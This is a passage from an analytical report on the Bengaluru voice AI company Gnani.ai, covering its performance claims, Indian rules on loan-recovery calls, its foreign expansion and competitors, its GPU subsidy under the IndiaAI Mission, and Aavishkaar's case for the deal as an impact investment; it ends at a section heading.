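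Gnani.ai's *Inya Workforce* page advertises 80% "first contact resolution" and accuracy above 99%. The 80% figure would be impressive if the company confirmed with customers that their problems were solved, but much less so if it counted every caller who didn't call back. *Karta AI Raises $3 Million* (Vardhan, 2026) reports that Karta AI, a younger Bengaluru company, claims about 70% "end-to-end" resolution of borrowers' queries at one home-loan lender, at roughly half the cost per query. Those queries included requests for account statements, and it is easy to check whether a statement arrived. Vardhan also points out that an incoming caller may raise several problems at once, while a payment reminder has one known purpose.

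The equivalent mistake in collections is to credit the software with money that borrowers would have paid anyway. Gnani.ai told MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East that its agents had helped clients recover more than a billion dollars in overdue payments, but measuring how much the calls added requires a comparison group. The Chinese lender collected 38% of its overdue money within days even with the weaker of its two methods, and some of those borrowers would surely have paid after a text message.

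Savings on staff can mislead in the same way. On its page for lenders, the company advertises a 70% cut in the operating cost of collections. Suppose a lender has Rs 100 crore overdue and spends Rs 2 crore on collecting it. A 70% cut would save it Rs 1.4 crore, but it would lose Rs 5 crore if repayments fell by 5 percentage points, as they did over a year on the Chinese lender's small debts.

### Indian rules in late 2026

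India's telecom regulator tightened its rules on commercial calls in February 2025 (TRAI, 2025). The amendments require businesses to disclose their use of auto-diallers and robocalls. A customer's consent to calls about an unfinished transaction lasts only seven days. Once a contract ends, the company needs the customer's explicit consent to make further service calls.

Financial companies also had to move their service and transactional calls to numbers in a dedicated 1600 series, which helps customers tell a real bank from a fraudster. TRAI gave commercial banks until 1 January 2026, larger non-bank lenders until 1 February and smaller ones until 1 March. In a separate order, it gave insurers until 15 February. An agent on Inya making these calls for a bank therefore has to use the same number series as the bank's staff.

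The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), which regulates lenders, issued new loan recovery rules on 6 August 2026. They replace the older instructions on 1 January 2027. The RBI's *Responsible Business Conduct* amendment for commercial banks (2026) allows recovery calls only between 8 a.m. and 7 p.m., unless the borrower agrees to another time. Collectors may discuss the debt only with the borrower or a guarantor. The amendment bans threats, excessive calling and false statements about the debt or the consequences of not paying. Matching rules cover non-bank lenders and housing finance companies, according to the RBI's press release (2026). The Chinese lender's collectors, who called until 8 p.m. and sometimes rang borrowers' relatives, would break several of these rules.

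The amendment does not mention AI callers. It defines a recovery agency as an outside "entity or individual" that a bank engages to help recover loans, which could well include a company such as Gnani.ai. But it also requires every recovery agent to hold a certificate from a training course, and software can't take the course. The RBI may treat an automated caller as the bank's own equipment, as an agent, or as something that needs separate rules. A careful bank would apply the limits on conduct to AI callers in any case, because a false statement about a late fee does the same harm whether it comes from a person or from software.

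Banks will also have to log the time and number of recovery calls and keep recordings for six months, or longer if a case is in court. They may give a recovery agency only the borrower information it needs for the job, and must guard against its misuse. Recordings of identifiable callers also fall under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023. The government issued detailed rules under that law in November 2025 and gave organisations 18 months to meet most of their duties.

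## Global expansion and competing voice AI companies

Gnani.ai says it has foreign customers, and in 2026 it began building a sales operation to find more. It has not published a figure for its foreign revenue.

### Gnani.ai's business outside India

In January 2026, Gopalan listed clients in the United States, Japan, the Philippines, Southeast Asia and parts of West Asia, according to Financial Express' *AI startups* (2026). A month later, Padmanabhan's *Gnani.ai in talks with investors for fresh funding, says CEO Ganesh Gopalan* (2026) gave the list as Japan, Indonesia, the Middle East and the United States. On the day of the funding announcement, Gopalan told Padmanabhan that the company had "entered" Japan and the Far East, was "working with" customers in West Asia and had "some" in the United States. "Working with" could cover anything from a signed contract to an unpaid trial. In these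 interviews, he named no foreign clients and gave no figures for any country.

Gnani.ai has long targeted the United States. In January 2023 it launched Assist365, which helps human call-centre staff during calls, with a release issued from San Francisco (Multichannel Merchant's *Customer Service Agents Gain Competitive Advantage with Gnani.ai’s Assist365* (2023)). It also announced a partnership with transcosmos, a contact-centre operator listed in Tokyo, to reach businesses in North America. Having "some customers" in the United States is a modest result after more than three years of marketing.

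The sales operation is newer. Deccan Herald's *Gnani.ai accelerates growth with 8 new senior leaders* (2026) reported on 6 May that the company had appointed eight managers, including Ankur Agrawal, who runs international business and partnerships. According to ChannelDrive, he has a decade of experience expanding software companies abroad. None of the other seven has an international title. On 6 October, Gnani AI announced from Dubai and Bengaluru that it was extending Ascent, its partner programme for contact-centre and customer-service firms, to the Middle East. A programme like this lets a company sell in a region without hiring many people there. No figures for partners signed or contracts won had appeared by early December.

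Gopalan said that 80 to 90% of the company's work is in India's smaller cities, which leaves 10 to 20% for Mumbai, Delhi, Bengaluru and all foreign countries combined. If revenue is split the same way, foreign sales in FY25 were at most about Rs 11 crore ($1.2 million) and probably much less. This estimate could be too low, because an American client may pay several times as much per call as an Indian one, and Gopalan may have been describing only his Indian business.

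Indian company law requires boards to report foreign-exchange earnings each year, so a better number is probably on file at the company registry. It would exclude any sales booked by a foreign subsidiary.

### What a new market requires

If Gnani.ai won a bank in Dubai as a customer, its Hindi and Malayalam support would be useful from the start, because Indians are the largest foreign community in the United Arab Emirates. Arabic would be harder, because everyday speech differs greatly between countries. CNTXT AI, an Abu Dhabi company, says its speech platform, Munsit, covers more than 25 dialects (Middle East AI News' *UAE-based CNTXT claims world’s most accurate Arabic AI voice*).

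Gnani.ai has spent years recording speech across India, and doing the same for Arabic would take years more. It could move faster by paying for another company's speech-to-text service, such as the Microsoft one its agent platform already offers. Only a dozen or so of the more than 40 languages Gnani.ai advertises are Indian, and it probably relies on outside suppliers for many of the others. But any competitor can buy the same service, so using one would give Gnani.ai no advantage in Arabic.

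The bank's calls also need local phone numbers, a connection to a local carrier and a link to the bank's dialling system. India's 1600-series numbers are no use in Dubai, and each country has its own rules on automated calls, recordings and consent.

Gopalan has criticised global providers for serving India from distant data centres, but the same criticism applies to Gnani.ai abroad. Bengaluru is roughly 14,000 kilometres from San Francisco, and light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a caller's words and the reply would spend at least 140 milliseconds in transit, and more in practice because cables don't run straight. For Dubai, about 2,700 kilometres away, the minimum is 27 milliseconds.

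In the Gulf, the main reason to host locally is control of data rather than speed. CNTXT lets clients run Munsit on their own premises, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *CNTXT AI launches Munsit, the world’s most accurate Arabic voice AI*. One vendor of Arabic speech software claims in its Microsoft Marketplace listing that dialects and data-sovereignty rules make generic models "insufficient" in the region. The vendor has an obvious interest in saying so, but a bank that must keep recordings in its own country can't use a service that runs only in Bengaluru.

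Much of the remaining work falls to systems integrators, the firms that connect a client's software. Oriserve, another voice AI vendor, tells them in *The AI programme your client asked for, without the platform risk* that they can bill for mapping the client's processes, connecting customer records, core systems and phone lines, and tuning the agent afterwards. Gnani.ai had sought such partners before Ascent. Its web page *Partner with the award-winning Conversational AI brand* invites consultancies and integrators to build, sell and install the company's software, and offers them training. However, a partner takes part of the fee and often keeps the relationship with the client.

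Competitors are already established in the places Gopalan lists. Exotel, an Indian company that sells phone and messaging services, claims more than 7,000 business customers and a growing presence in the Emirates, Southeast Asia and Africa (IDC's *Why Partner*). RevComm, a Japanese maker of call-centre software that prompts human staff, lists contacts for Japan and Indonesia in a catalogue from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. CoRover, an Indian rival, told the Financial Express that it operates in the United States, Britain, France, Japan and the Emirates.

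CNTXT reports more than 250 organisations and just over one million minutes of audio, an average of about 67 hours each. Many of these organisations were probably still trying the product out, which is a reason not to take customer counts at face value.

### What competitors have raised

| Company | Date | Amount | Business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giga | November 2025 | $61 million, Series A | Voice agents for customer support |
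| Gnani.ai | March 2026 | $10 million, Series B | Voice agents, mainly for Indian lenders and insurers |
| Equal AI | June 2026 | $30 million, Series B | Consumer call assistant and identity checks |
| Kapture CX | June 2026 | $10 million, pre-Series B | Customer-service software |
| Sarvam AI | June and August 2026 | $308 million, Series B | AI models and infrastructure for India |
| Karta AI | October 2026 | $3 million, seed | Incoming calls to banks, lenders and insurers |
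| Soket AI | November 2026 | $4 million | AI models built in India |

Kapture CX is the closest match to Gnani.ai. It also raised $10 million and has similar plans to spend it on foreign markets and research. In *Bajaj Finserv Ventures invests in Kapture CX ahead of AI fund launch* (VCCircle, 2026), the company said it had quadrupled its revenue since 2023, become profitable and signed up more than 1,000 businesses in 18 countries. Like Gnani.ai, it did not say how much of its revenue comes from abroad, but its foreign business looks broader.

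Giga, in San Francisco, raised six times as much as Gnani.ai at an earlier stage. Its software handles support calls for the delivery company DoorDash, and co-founder Varun Vummadi says several financial companies already use it, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Voice AI startup Giga raises $61 million*. For finance and health care, Giga runs open-source models on the client's own cloud and, according to Vummadi, never has access to the client's data. That would solve the hosting problem in most countries, and Gnani.ai will probably compete with Giga in the United States.

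Equal AI is a different sort of threat because its app answers people's incoming calls, asks what the caller wants and screens out spam. It had a million monthly users within eight months of launch, according to VCCircle's *AI call assistant startup Equal raises Series B funding* (2026). That is a tiny share of India's phone owners, but if such apps spread, a lender's automated reminder will often reach an app instead of the borrower.

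Sarvam raised about 20 times as much in one year as Gnani.ai had in ten. HCLTech, an Indian IT services company, supplied $150 million of the $234 million first close in June, according to The Next Web's *Sarvam becomes India’s newest AI unicorn with a $234m round*. In August NVIDIA and three other investors added $74 million, which completed the round at a valuation of $1.5 billion (Entrepreneur India's *NVIDIA Leads USD 74 Million Investment in Sarvam AI* (2026)). Gnani.ai had raised roughly $15 million in total by the time of its own round, according to TelecomLive's *‘Wining in AI requires owning the entire software pipeline’*. Sarvam also gained a large shareholder in HCLTech, which installs software for big companies, while Gnani.ai has to recruit such partners one at a time.

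Financial companies, Gnani.ai's natural customers, are also investing in its competitors. Bajaj Finserv's investment arm led Kapture's round, and Bajaj Finance, a lender in the same group, uses Kapture's software. In November Bajaj Finance and Pennant Technologies, which sells software to banks, put $2 million each into Soket AI (Business Standard's *Pennant Technologies Invests USD 2 Million in Soket AI* (2026)). Soket builds AI models, and Pennant expects the deal to strengthen its own AI agents for banks. These investments give Bajaj a reason to prefer companies it partly owns, though a lender can buy from several suppliers, including Gnani.ai.

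### The case for a specialist

When asked about global technology companies, Gopalan told Padmanabhan that business results would decide the competition and that "you need to understand the customer domain". A collections agent has to follow one lender's rules on part-payments, record the outcome under the right code and work with a loan system that may be decades old, and a general model does not come with these abilities.

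Gnani.ai's accounts lend this some support. Its revenue more than doubled in FY25 and it made a small profit, even though much larger companies were already selling speech and language models in India. Kapture's growth is further evidence. Nolan cites a forecast that the market will grow from $3.14 billion in 2024 to $47.5 billion in 2034. Ten-year forecasts deserve little trust, but Gnani.ai's revenue was about 0.2% of the 2024 figure, so it could grow for years without taking business from large competitors.

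Domain knowledge protects a company only until competitors acquire it. Vummadi claims that Giga can start work for a large client in under two weeks by loading the client's policies and transcripts of past support calls. DoorDash's co-founder Andy Fang reported fewer escalations and faster resolutions but gave no numbers. Debt collection has stricter procedures than food delivery, so two weeks may be optimistic for a bank. Even so, much of what Gnani.ai has learned about a lender is in the lender's own recordings, which the lender can give to a competitor.

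Gopalan also argues that a company should own its models. He told The Mainstream that "wrapper" products, which rely on other companies' models, may not survive at scale. A wrapper pays its supplier for every minute of calls and can't fix faults in the model itself. The per-minute fee matters in India, where Sarvam advertises a price of Re 1 a minute, only about one US cent.

Bolna, an Indian start-up, is also concerned about cost, but it combines many suppliers' models instead of owning them. Its Y Combinator profile argues that no one model suits every call. A delivery driver in Bengaluru needs a fast Kannada model that copes with noise, whereas a recruitment call to an engineer needs a slower model that reasons better. Gnani.ai partly accepts this argument. Gopalan told MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East that Inya's clients can choose different models for transcription, reasoning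 and summaries. When a client picks one from OpenAI or Google, Gnani.ai is also running a wrapper around another company's model. Without a published gross margin, outsiders can't tell whether owning the models is profitable.

### The case for general models

The opposing view is that general voice models are improving and getting cheaper so quickly that a specialist's own models will soon be an expense rather than an advantage. Several are already on sale in India. ElevenLabs, Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell transcription in Indian languages, and OpenAI and Google have voice-to-voice models that work in Hindi.

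Gnani.ai's own tests provide some of the best evidence for this view. On rural Hindi, its lead over ElevenLabs shrank from about 11 points in the earlier round to between five and six in June 2026. Microsoft improved too, but Gnani.ai improved slightly more, so not all general providers are catching up. The free model IndicConformer came within a point of ElevenLabs in Hindi on the Voice of India test in April. A start-up can now get usable Indian speech recognition for little more than the cost of running it.

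Karta AI, founded in 2024, told Vardhan that it handles about two million conversations a month in more than 25 languages. With $3 million of seed money, it is unlikely to have trained speech models for all of them. LiveKit, an American company, sells the infrastructure for carrying live audio between callers and AI models, and has raised $100 million at a valuation of $1 billion. LiveKit says voice AI had spread to thousands of applications by April 2025. In Bengaluru, Vaani AI Research planned to launch a self-service platform in October 2026 that combines speech models with phone connections (Business Standard's *Vaani AI Research will launch Self-Serve Platform* (2026)).

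The large laboratories are also recruiting local partners. OpenAI added NxtGen, a Bengaluru cloud company, in October (Business Standard's *NxtGen Named an OpenAI Select Partner within the OpenAI Partner Network* (2026)). In November it added Nextgen, a separate company in the Emirates with more than 50 business clients, according to EconoTimes' *Nextgen Joins OpenAI Select Partner Network for UAE AI Deployments* (2026). In December Google Cloud expanded its partnership with the Indian IT company Tech Mahindra to bring its Gemini models to more businesses (TradeArabia's *Tech Mahindra, Google Cloud expand strategic partnership* (2026)). None of these deals is specifically about voice, but they give the laboratories local firms that can handle the installation and integration work a specialist would otherwise claim.

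The evidence on price is weaker than on quality because nobody appears to have published what each provider charges for a minute of Hindi phone conversation. At one cent a minute, competitors have little room to charge less. Low prices in India may protect Gnani.ai in its home market for longer than its accuracy does.

Sarvam may be the more immediate threat. Dhruvaraj (2026), in *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?*, describes how Sarvam trains its models from scratch in India and makes localisation and deployment part of the product. Gnani.ai uses much the same argument against global companies, but it does not work against Sarvam, which also has more money and better results on independent speech tests. Gnani.ai's remaining advantage over Sarvam is its long experience with lenders and the systems it has already connected for them. That advantage is most useful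 in India, because in Dubai or Tokyo Gnani.ai would have to learn new regulations, connect to unfamiliar banking systems and probably rent its speech recognition.

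## Sovereign AI and the IndiaAI Mission

Gnani.ai's largest known backer is the Indian government. In September 2025, seven months before the funding announcement, its IndiaAI Mission ordered about Rs 177 crore of computing for the company, nearly twice the Rs 94 crore that investors later contributed. The cabinet had approved the Mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of Rs 10,372 crore. Computing gets the largest share, Rs 4,563 crore, and a centre that supports Indian-built models gets Rs 1,971 crore, as Agrawal reported in *Big chunk of India AI Mission fund to go into AI compute* (2024).

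### How the government chose Gnani.ai

On 30 January 2025, India's electronics and IT ministry (MeitY) invited proposals for foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The models had to be trained on Indian datasets. The criteria included the team's ability, the technical plan, the timetable, the likely uses and the budget (MeitY, *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives*, 2025). The ministry had received 506 proposals by the end of April (IndiaAI, *Building India's Foundational AI Models*).

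The government picked Sarvam AI first, on 26 April, and added Gnani.ai, Soket AI and Gan AI on 30 May. In September it added eight more builders, including the IT company Tech Mahindra and BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay (Inc42's *IndiaAI Mission*).

Gnani.ai's task was to build a 14-billion-parameter voice model that handles several languages in real time and has "advanced reasoning capabilities", according to the Press Information Bureau's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). The same release describes the Sarvam and Soket models as open source, but not the Gnani.ai and Gan AI models. Support depends on milestones, which neither the government nor Gnani.ai has published. Eighteen months after its selection, the company had shown a 5-billion-parameter preview but had not publicly launched the larger model.

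A company that builds a model with the Mission's support can sell it. Abhishek Singh, who headed IndiaAI, the agency that runs the Mission, said "the government will retain full autonomy to use it for public good", according to Outlook Business' *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission*. That could mean the government gets a copy of the finished model, or only free use of Gnani.ai's service. The difference would matter if the company closed or changed hands.

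### The shared pool of chips

Companies train large models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Under the Mission, Indian cloud companies bid to rent out GPUs, and the government doesn't buy a stock of its own. The lowest bid for each type of GPU sets the price, and other bidders can join by matching it. In January 2025, the lowest bid for a year's rental of one common type of NVIDIA H100 was Rs 130 an hour, against a listed market price of Rs 352.50.

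The Mission then pays up to 40% of the bill for approved users. In July 2025 the IT minister told Parliament that an H100 cost Rs 92 an hour and the average GPU Rs 65, according to The Morung Express' *IndiaAI Mission*. The H100 figure is almost certainly the price after subsidy, because the lowest on-demand bid that May was Rs 153, which a 40% subsidy would reduce to about Rs 92.

The pool held 38,231 GPUs by March 2026, when the Mission had approved 190 projects (Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026)). But official totals can exceed the number of GPUs installed. In mid-June 2025, cloud companies had installed only about 17,300 of the 34,333 GPUs approved by then, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*.

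Gnani.ai's chips come from E2E Networks, a listed Indian cloud company. JM Financial Services (2025) gives the size of the order as 12,994,560 GPU hours over 360 days, on H100s and the newer H200s. That works out at:

12,994,560 ÷ (360 × 24) = 1,504 GPUs

Rs 177 crore ÷ 12,994,560 = about Rs 136 per GPU hour

Delivery of the chips was slow. On 12 November 2025, more than five months after Gnani.ai's selection, E2E Networks (2025) told investors that the order was still not live. Three weeks later, E2E Networks' *Intimation under Regulation 30 of SEBI (Listing Obligations and Disclosure Requirements) Regulations* (2025) reported that work had begun and that all the chips should be running by mid-January 2026. Gnani.ai unveiled its preview model a month after that date, so it either trained the model quickly or did much of the work on other machines.

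The government told Parliament in July 2026 that it had sanctioned 9.3 million GPU hours for research and development, Kotak Neo reported. Gnani.ai's order alone is larger than that, so the total probably leaves out some or all of the foundation-model builders.

### Who pays, and on what terms

Accounts of the subsidy for foundation models range from 25% to 100%. Das (2025), in *India AI Mission scales up with 16k GPUs, new models*, reported that Gnani.ai and the two other start-ups chosen that day would get the chips for free. Outlook Business's *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups Building Foundational AI* also reports a full subsidy for training such models, and 40% for other work, such as running a finished model for customers. But the same article puts Sarvam's subsidy at Rs 98.68 crore on a computing bill of Rs 246.71 crore, or 40%. In February 2026, *India AI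 Stack*, from the government's Press Information Bureau (2026), put the support at up to 25% of computing costs, through a mix of grants and equity.

Gnani.ai's accounts make the lower figures hard to believe. With a 40% subsidy, it would owe about Rs 106 crore, roughly twice its FY25 revenue and more than the funding round. A full or nearly full subsidy is much more likely. The 25% may refer to a payment on top of the computing, since Sachdeva's *From Proposals to Products* describes an additional allocation for datasets and staff.

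The government may receive shares in return for the free computing it gives AI builders. The Mission planned to support builders first with grants or computing credits and later with "equity-based funding", according to IndiaAI's *Information webinar on Call for Proposals for India's Foundation AI Models*. Outlook Business' *Govt May Take Equity Stake In AI model Makers* also reported that the government might become a shareholder. Neither account mentions convertible debt, a loan that can turn into shares. Gnani.ai's contract is private. If the government converted the full Rs 177 crore into shares at the Series B price, it would own 17 or 18% of the company, about twice the stake that Aavishkaar and Info Edge bought, according to the reported filing.

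### What the private money no longer has to cover

At Rs 92 an hour, Gnani.ai's entire Rs 94 crore round would buy about 10.2 million H100 hours, enough to run 1,024 GPUs for about 416 days. Gan AI received 1,024 H200s for a year, which cost the Mission Rs 88 crore (India Infoline's *E2E Networks Wins ₹88 Crore GPU Infrastructure Contract from IndiaAI* (2025)). Paying for a similar allotment would use most of Gnani.ai's round, leaving about Rs 6 crore for salaries and other expenses.

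Even that comparison overstates the round's buying power, because the Rs 92 price already reflects a public subsidy. The table shows how much Rs 94 crore would buy at other prices.

| Price per GPU hour | Hours for Rs 94 crore | Share of Gnani.ai's allotment |
|---|---|---|
| Rs 92, H100 after the 40% subsidy | 10.2 million | 79% |
| Rs 136, average in Gnani.ai's order | 6.9 million | 53% |
| Rs 200, the government's minimum for global rates | 4.7 million | 36% |
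| Rs 352.50, listed market price in January 2025 | 2.7 million | 21% |

The last row probably overstates the saving, since large customers rarely pay list prices. Sarvam's computing bill would have been more than twice the size of Gnani.ai's Series B at any of these prices.

With the training bill paid, a company can spend investors' money on staff, sales, recordings and the computing needed to answer customers' calls. Data can be a large expense. Soket's chief executive, Abhishek Upperwal, asked the government for Rs 14.5 crore in cash to prepare training data and didn't know whether he would get it, according to Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models*. Gopalan was confident of getting computing support but didn't say what else Gnani.ai had requested (Inc42's *Inside India's High-Stakes Bet To Build Its Own GPT*). Gnani.ai needed less help than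 most with data because it had been collecting Indian speech since 2017.

The saving lasts only 360 days, which end by about mid-January 2027 if access to the chips began on schedule. Renting the same 1,504 GPUs for another year at the same rate would cost about Rs 180 crore, more than three times Gnani.ai's FY25 revenue. The company will need far fewer chips once it has finished training, but if the 14-billion-parameter model is late, Gnani.ai will need more public help or another large funding round.

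### Five meanings of "sovereign"

Indian officials and companies use "sovereign AI" to mean at least five things: Indian ownership, Indian training data, hosting in India, weights that anyone can download, and independence from foreign chips and software. A model can have any of these without the others.

Gnani.ai qualifies fairly easily on ownership because it is a Bengaluru company and an Indian firm led its Series B, although some of its capital, including Samsung's, comes from abroad. However, Sachdeva notes that builders keep the intellectual property in their models, so a foreign company that bought Gnani.ai would presumably get the model too, unless the contract prevents it.

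Das uses the second meaning, defining sovereign models as ones trained on a nation's own datasets. Gnani.ai's speech data probably meets this definition. Voice&Data's *Gnani.ai unveils Inya VoiceOS under India AI Mission* describes the training material as a large "sovereign" voice dataset, and the company claims more than 14 million hours of Indian speech. The 8 trillion tokens of text used to train the same model are less likely to meet it. Far less text than that is publicly available in Indian languages, so much of it is probably English or machine-generated.

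Under the Mission's order, E2E, an Indian cloud company, hosts the training. Live calls may involve foreign companies, depending on which model the client chooses. A bank using Gnani.ai's own models relies on an Indian supplier, but one that selects an OpenAI or Google model on the Inya platform may be sending callers' words abroad.

Gnani.ai has not released the weights of its transcriber, Prisma v2.5, or of Inya VoiceOS. The transcriber's Hugging Face page, *Gnani Prisma v2.5*, describes it as "not an open model" and rules out running it offline. Sarvam, by contrast, published its 30-billion and 105-billion-parameter models in March 2026. A bank that relies on an open model can keep running it if the developer goes out of business, while Gnani.ai's clients would lose the service.

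No Indian builder passes the last test. Sachdeva says that all the models the Mission chose are being trained on imported chips. Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support* acknowledges that GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country", without naming it. Netweb makes servers in India under a government manufacturing scheme, but they use NVIDIA processors. Gnani.ai has also depended on NVIDIA's software, using its Riva toolkit for the speech model it announced in 2024.

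A start-up can't fix this. The chip plant that Tata Electronics is building in Gujarat will cost Rs 91,526 crore, nearly nine times the Mission's budget, and its most advanced process will be 28 nanometres, according to Lokmat Times. Chips for training large models need processes of about 5 nanometres or less.

Each kind of sovereignty protects against a different risk. If an American company stopped serving Indian banks, an Indian-owned model hosted in India would keep working. If the United States restricted chip exports, Gnani.ai could keep using chips already in India but would struggle to train a bigger model. If Gnani.ai failed or raised its prices sharply, open weights would help its clients but Indian ownership would not.

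### The case for public support

The case starts from the premise that India needs speech technology that works in its own languages and can't rely on foreign companies to provide it. The need is real, but foreign companies already meet part of it. Most companies building voice apps in India were using Google's speech services in September 2025, according to Analytics India Magazine's *IndiaAI Risks Losing Its Voice to OpenAI*. Foreign models vary in accuracy. In the Voice of India test, a Google model led in two languages, while OpenAI's transcriber got most of the Tamil wrong. Foreign suppliers can also withdraw a service or change its price, no matter how accurate it is.

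Supporters also have to show that private investors would not have paid for the model anyway. Sudarshan Kamath, founder of the voice AI company smallest.ai, told Analytics India Magazine that any company with more than $10 million could build a speech-to-speech model in one language within a year. "The problem is not capital," he said, blaming a lack of talent, focus and intent. Vivekananda Pani, co-founder of Reverie Language Technologies, replied that it takes enormous resources and that India would be conceding the race without timely support. Both men have an interest in the answer, since Kamath competes with Gnani.ai and Pani's company works on Indian-language technology.

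A rough calculation supports Kamath's view. If Gnani.ai trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the same amount of data as its preview, the run would take about 740,000 H100 hours at the efficiency assumed earlier. That is under 6% of its allotment and would cost about Rs 10 crore at Rs 136 an hour. Experiments and failed runs would add a lot, but even at five times that cost, the company could have paid with a little over half of its Series B. Public computing therefore probably made the project faster and safer but wasn't essential to it. The case for public computing is stronger for BharatGen, which is to receive Rs 988.6 crore and plans a trillion-parameter model.

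Gnani.ai's 14-billion-parameter model is a suitable size for a phone agent, provided that it reasons well enough to handle a bank's customers. A phone agent has to reply within about a second and cost very little per minute. At about 28 gigabytes, the model fits on one H100 and can reply faster than a much larger model on the same hardware. Akshita Singh reported in *India's AI compute race* (2026) that Hari Balaji, a consultant at EY India, argued for concentrating the country's GPUs on a few deserving builders because scale matters so much for the most advanced models. By that standard, however, Gnani.ai's model is a modest use of public chips.

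The government's support could also come too late. Analytics India Magazine warned in September 2025 that the Mission, which it said had not yet produced a foundation model, could become irrelevant if OpenAI released good Indian-language speech services first. Ankush Sabharwal, who runs the Indian voice company CoRover, answered that delay doesn't matter if the builders know what they are doing. Events since then support the magazine's warning more than Sabharwal's answer, because OpenAI and Google now sell voice models that work in Hindi, while Gnani.ai's main commission has yet to appear.

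It is unclear what taxpayers get for Rs 177 crore. Gnani.ai keeps the model, sells access to it and doesn't publish the weights. Its valuation quadrupled between 2024 and 2026, although revenue growth explains much of the rise. Sachdeva also finds little public information about whether anyone is using the supported models. It is also unclear how many of them are finished. She lists Vachana, which she describes as a "voice stack", as Gnani.ai's launched model under the Mission, but the company was commissioned to build a 14-billion-parameter voice model with advanced reasoning.

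Defenders can reply that ownership gives a company a reason to maintain and improve its model, and that Indian clients gain a domestic supplier. Paying by milestone should also limit the loss if a project fails, and the government has reserved the right to use the results. These are reasonable answers to the complaint about private gain, and an equity stake would strengthen them by giving taxpayers a share of any profit. But they don't justify secrecy about results. For Rs 177 crore, the government could reasonably have insisted that Gnani.ai submit its models to an independent test such as Voice of India, which the company could do while keeping its weights private.

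### The agreement with Karnataka

Indian AI companies lack more than computing power. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs the research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, told Business Standard that the country is short of researchers who can work on new model designs and on training data. He doubted that broad AI literacy courses would fix the shortage.

In November 2026, at the Bangalore Tech Summit, Gnani.ai signed an agreement with Karnataka's department of electronics, IT and biotechnology to train 1,000 students in voice and agentic AI. The students will get access to the company's models, development tools and computing resources, according to Hindustan Times. Those who learn to build agents with these tools will be useful hires for banks, software firms and Gnani.ai itself. Few are likely to become the researchers Subbarao has in mind unless the course teaches much more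 than how to use the company's products.

The agreement is a memorandum of understanding, which usually sets out intentions rather than binding duties. It is also small compared with the AI training for 63,200 students and professionals that Karnataka announced at the same summit (BioSpectrum India's *Karnataka announces AI skilling programme for 63,200 students and professionals*).

In August, Karnataka began exploring pilot projects with the American company ElevenLabs in training, health care, culture and citizen services, according to Rediff's *Karnataka Government Partners With ElevenLabs For AI-Powered Citizen Services* (2026). Gnani.ai may therefore have to compete with a foreign company for government work even in its home state.

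## Aavishkaar's case for the deal as an impact investment

Aavishkaar Capital presents itself as an impact investor, so it has to show that its money does some social good as well as earning a profit. *Core Characteristics of Impact Investing*, published by the field's main association, the Global Impact Investing Network (GIIN), says an impact investor must intend to do good, measure the result and aim for a financial return. This is a fair standard for Aavishkaar, since Aavishkaar Group's *Transformational Impact* (2025) claims that the group helped establish GIIN.

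For a deal to count as an impact investment, only the investor has to intend the impact. The *2025 Disclosure Statement* (2025) from Proparco, the French development finance institution, sets out a voluntary code called the Impact Principles, under which the company receiving the money need not share the investor's aims. Gnani.ai can therefore be an ordinary commercial business and still qualify for impact investment.

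Aavishkaar expects a return. Its founder, Vineet Rai, told ION Analytics that its next fund would aim to return 2.5 to 3 times its investors' money in dollars, at 18 to 22% a year, which implies holding each company for about five and a half years. For Gnani.ai to match that return, its valuation would have to rise from Rs 818 crore to roughly Rs 2,000 crore to Rs 2,450 crore by late 2031, or more if the rupee falls.

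A fund can meet the whole definition without changing anything, because the good might have happened anyway. Additionality is the part that would not have:

additional benefit = benefit with the investment − benefit without it

If Gnani.ai's software helps a million illiterate people check their bank balances next year, but would have helped 950,000 of them with someone else's money, Aavishkaar can take credit for 50,000. Investors have to estimate the 950,000 because nobody can observe what would have happened without Aavishkaar. Under the Impact Principles, reproduced in IFC's *Disclosure Statement* (2025), fund managers should document a credible account of their own contribution to each investment. IFC, the World Bank's International Finance Corporation, is one of Aavishkaar's backers.

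### Which fund invested

Neither Aavishkaar's release nor the reports by Entrepreneur India and Bar & Bench name the fund that bought the shares. It was most likely Aavishkaar India Fund VI, which closed at $150 million in 2023. According to Early Warning System's *Aavishkaar VI*, a summary of IFC's plan to invest in the fund, it usually invests $5 million to $20 million in each of about 15 companies. The alternatives fit less well because Aavishkaar's defence and deep-tech fund with Jamwant Ventures targets seed and Series A rounds, according to Business Standard, and its seventh main fund was still a plan in Outlook Business' *Aavishkaar Plans to Launch 7th Fund in 2026 With a ₹2,000-Cr Target*.

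Fund VI concentrates on financial inclusion, sustainable agriculture and essential services. Software that makes phone calls for banks fits that focus only if it helps people use financial services. Rai also told ION Analytics that the fund can invest at most 10% of its money, or $15 million, in "disruptive" companies and those without revenue. Gnani.ai has revenue and a small profit, so Aavishkaar could treat it as an ordinary growth company. If it counted as disruptive, a $10 million investment would use two thirds of the allowance.

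The fund's reporting duties are in private contracts, but some of its backers' aims are public. British International Investment, the UK's development finance institution, wanted the fund to serve low-income communities and support jobs, according to Entrepreneur India's *Aavishkaar Capital Announces First Close Of Eighth Impact Fund*. *Aavishkaar hits $130m first close on latest India impact fund* (Niessner, 2022) reported a goal for 30% of the fund's investments to meet the 2X criteria, a standard for investments that benefit women as owners, managers, workers or customers. IFC's *AIMM General Guidance Note* describes how IFC scores its own projects on their direct, indirect and market-wide effects, but the project here would presumably be the whole fund, not Gnani.ai.

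If Fund VI is the investor, Aavishkaar almost certainly tells IFC and British International Investment something about Gnani.ai's social effects, but that information isn't public.

### Maheshwari's argument

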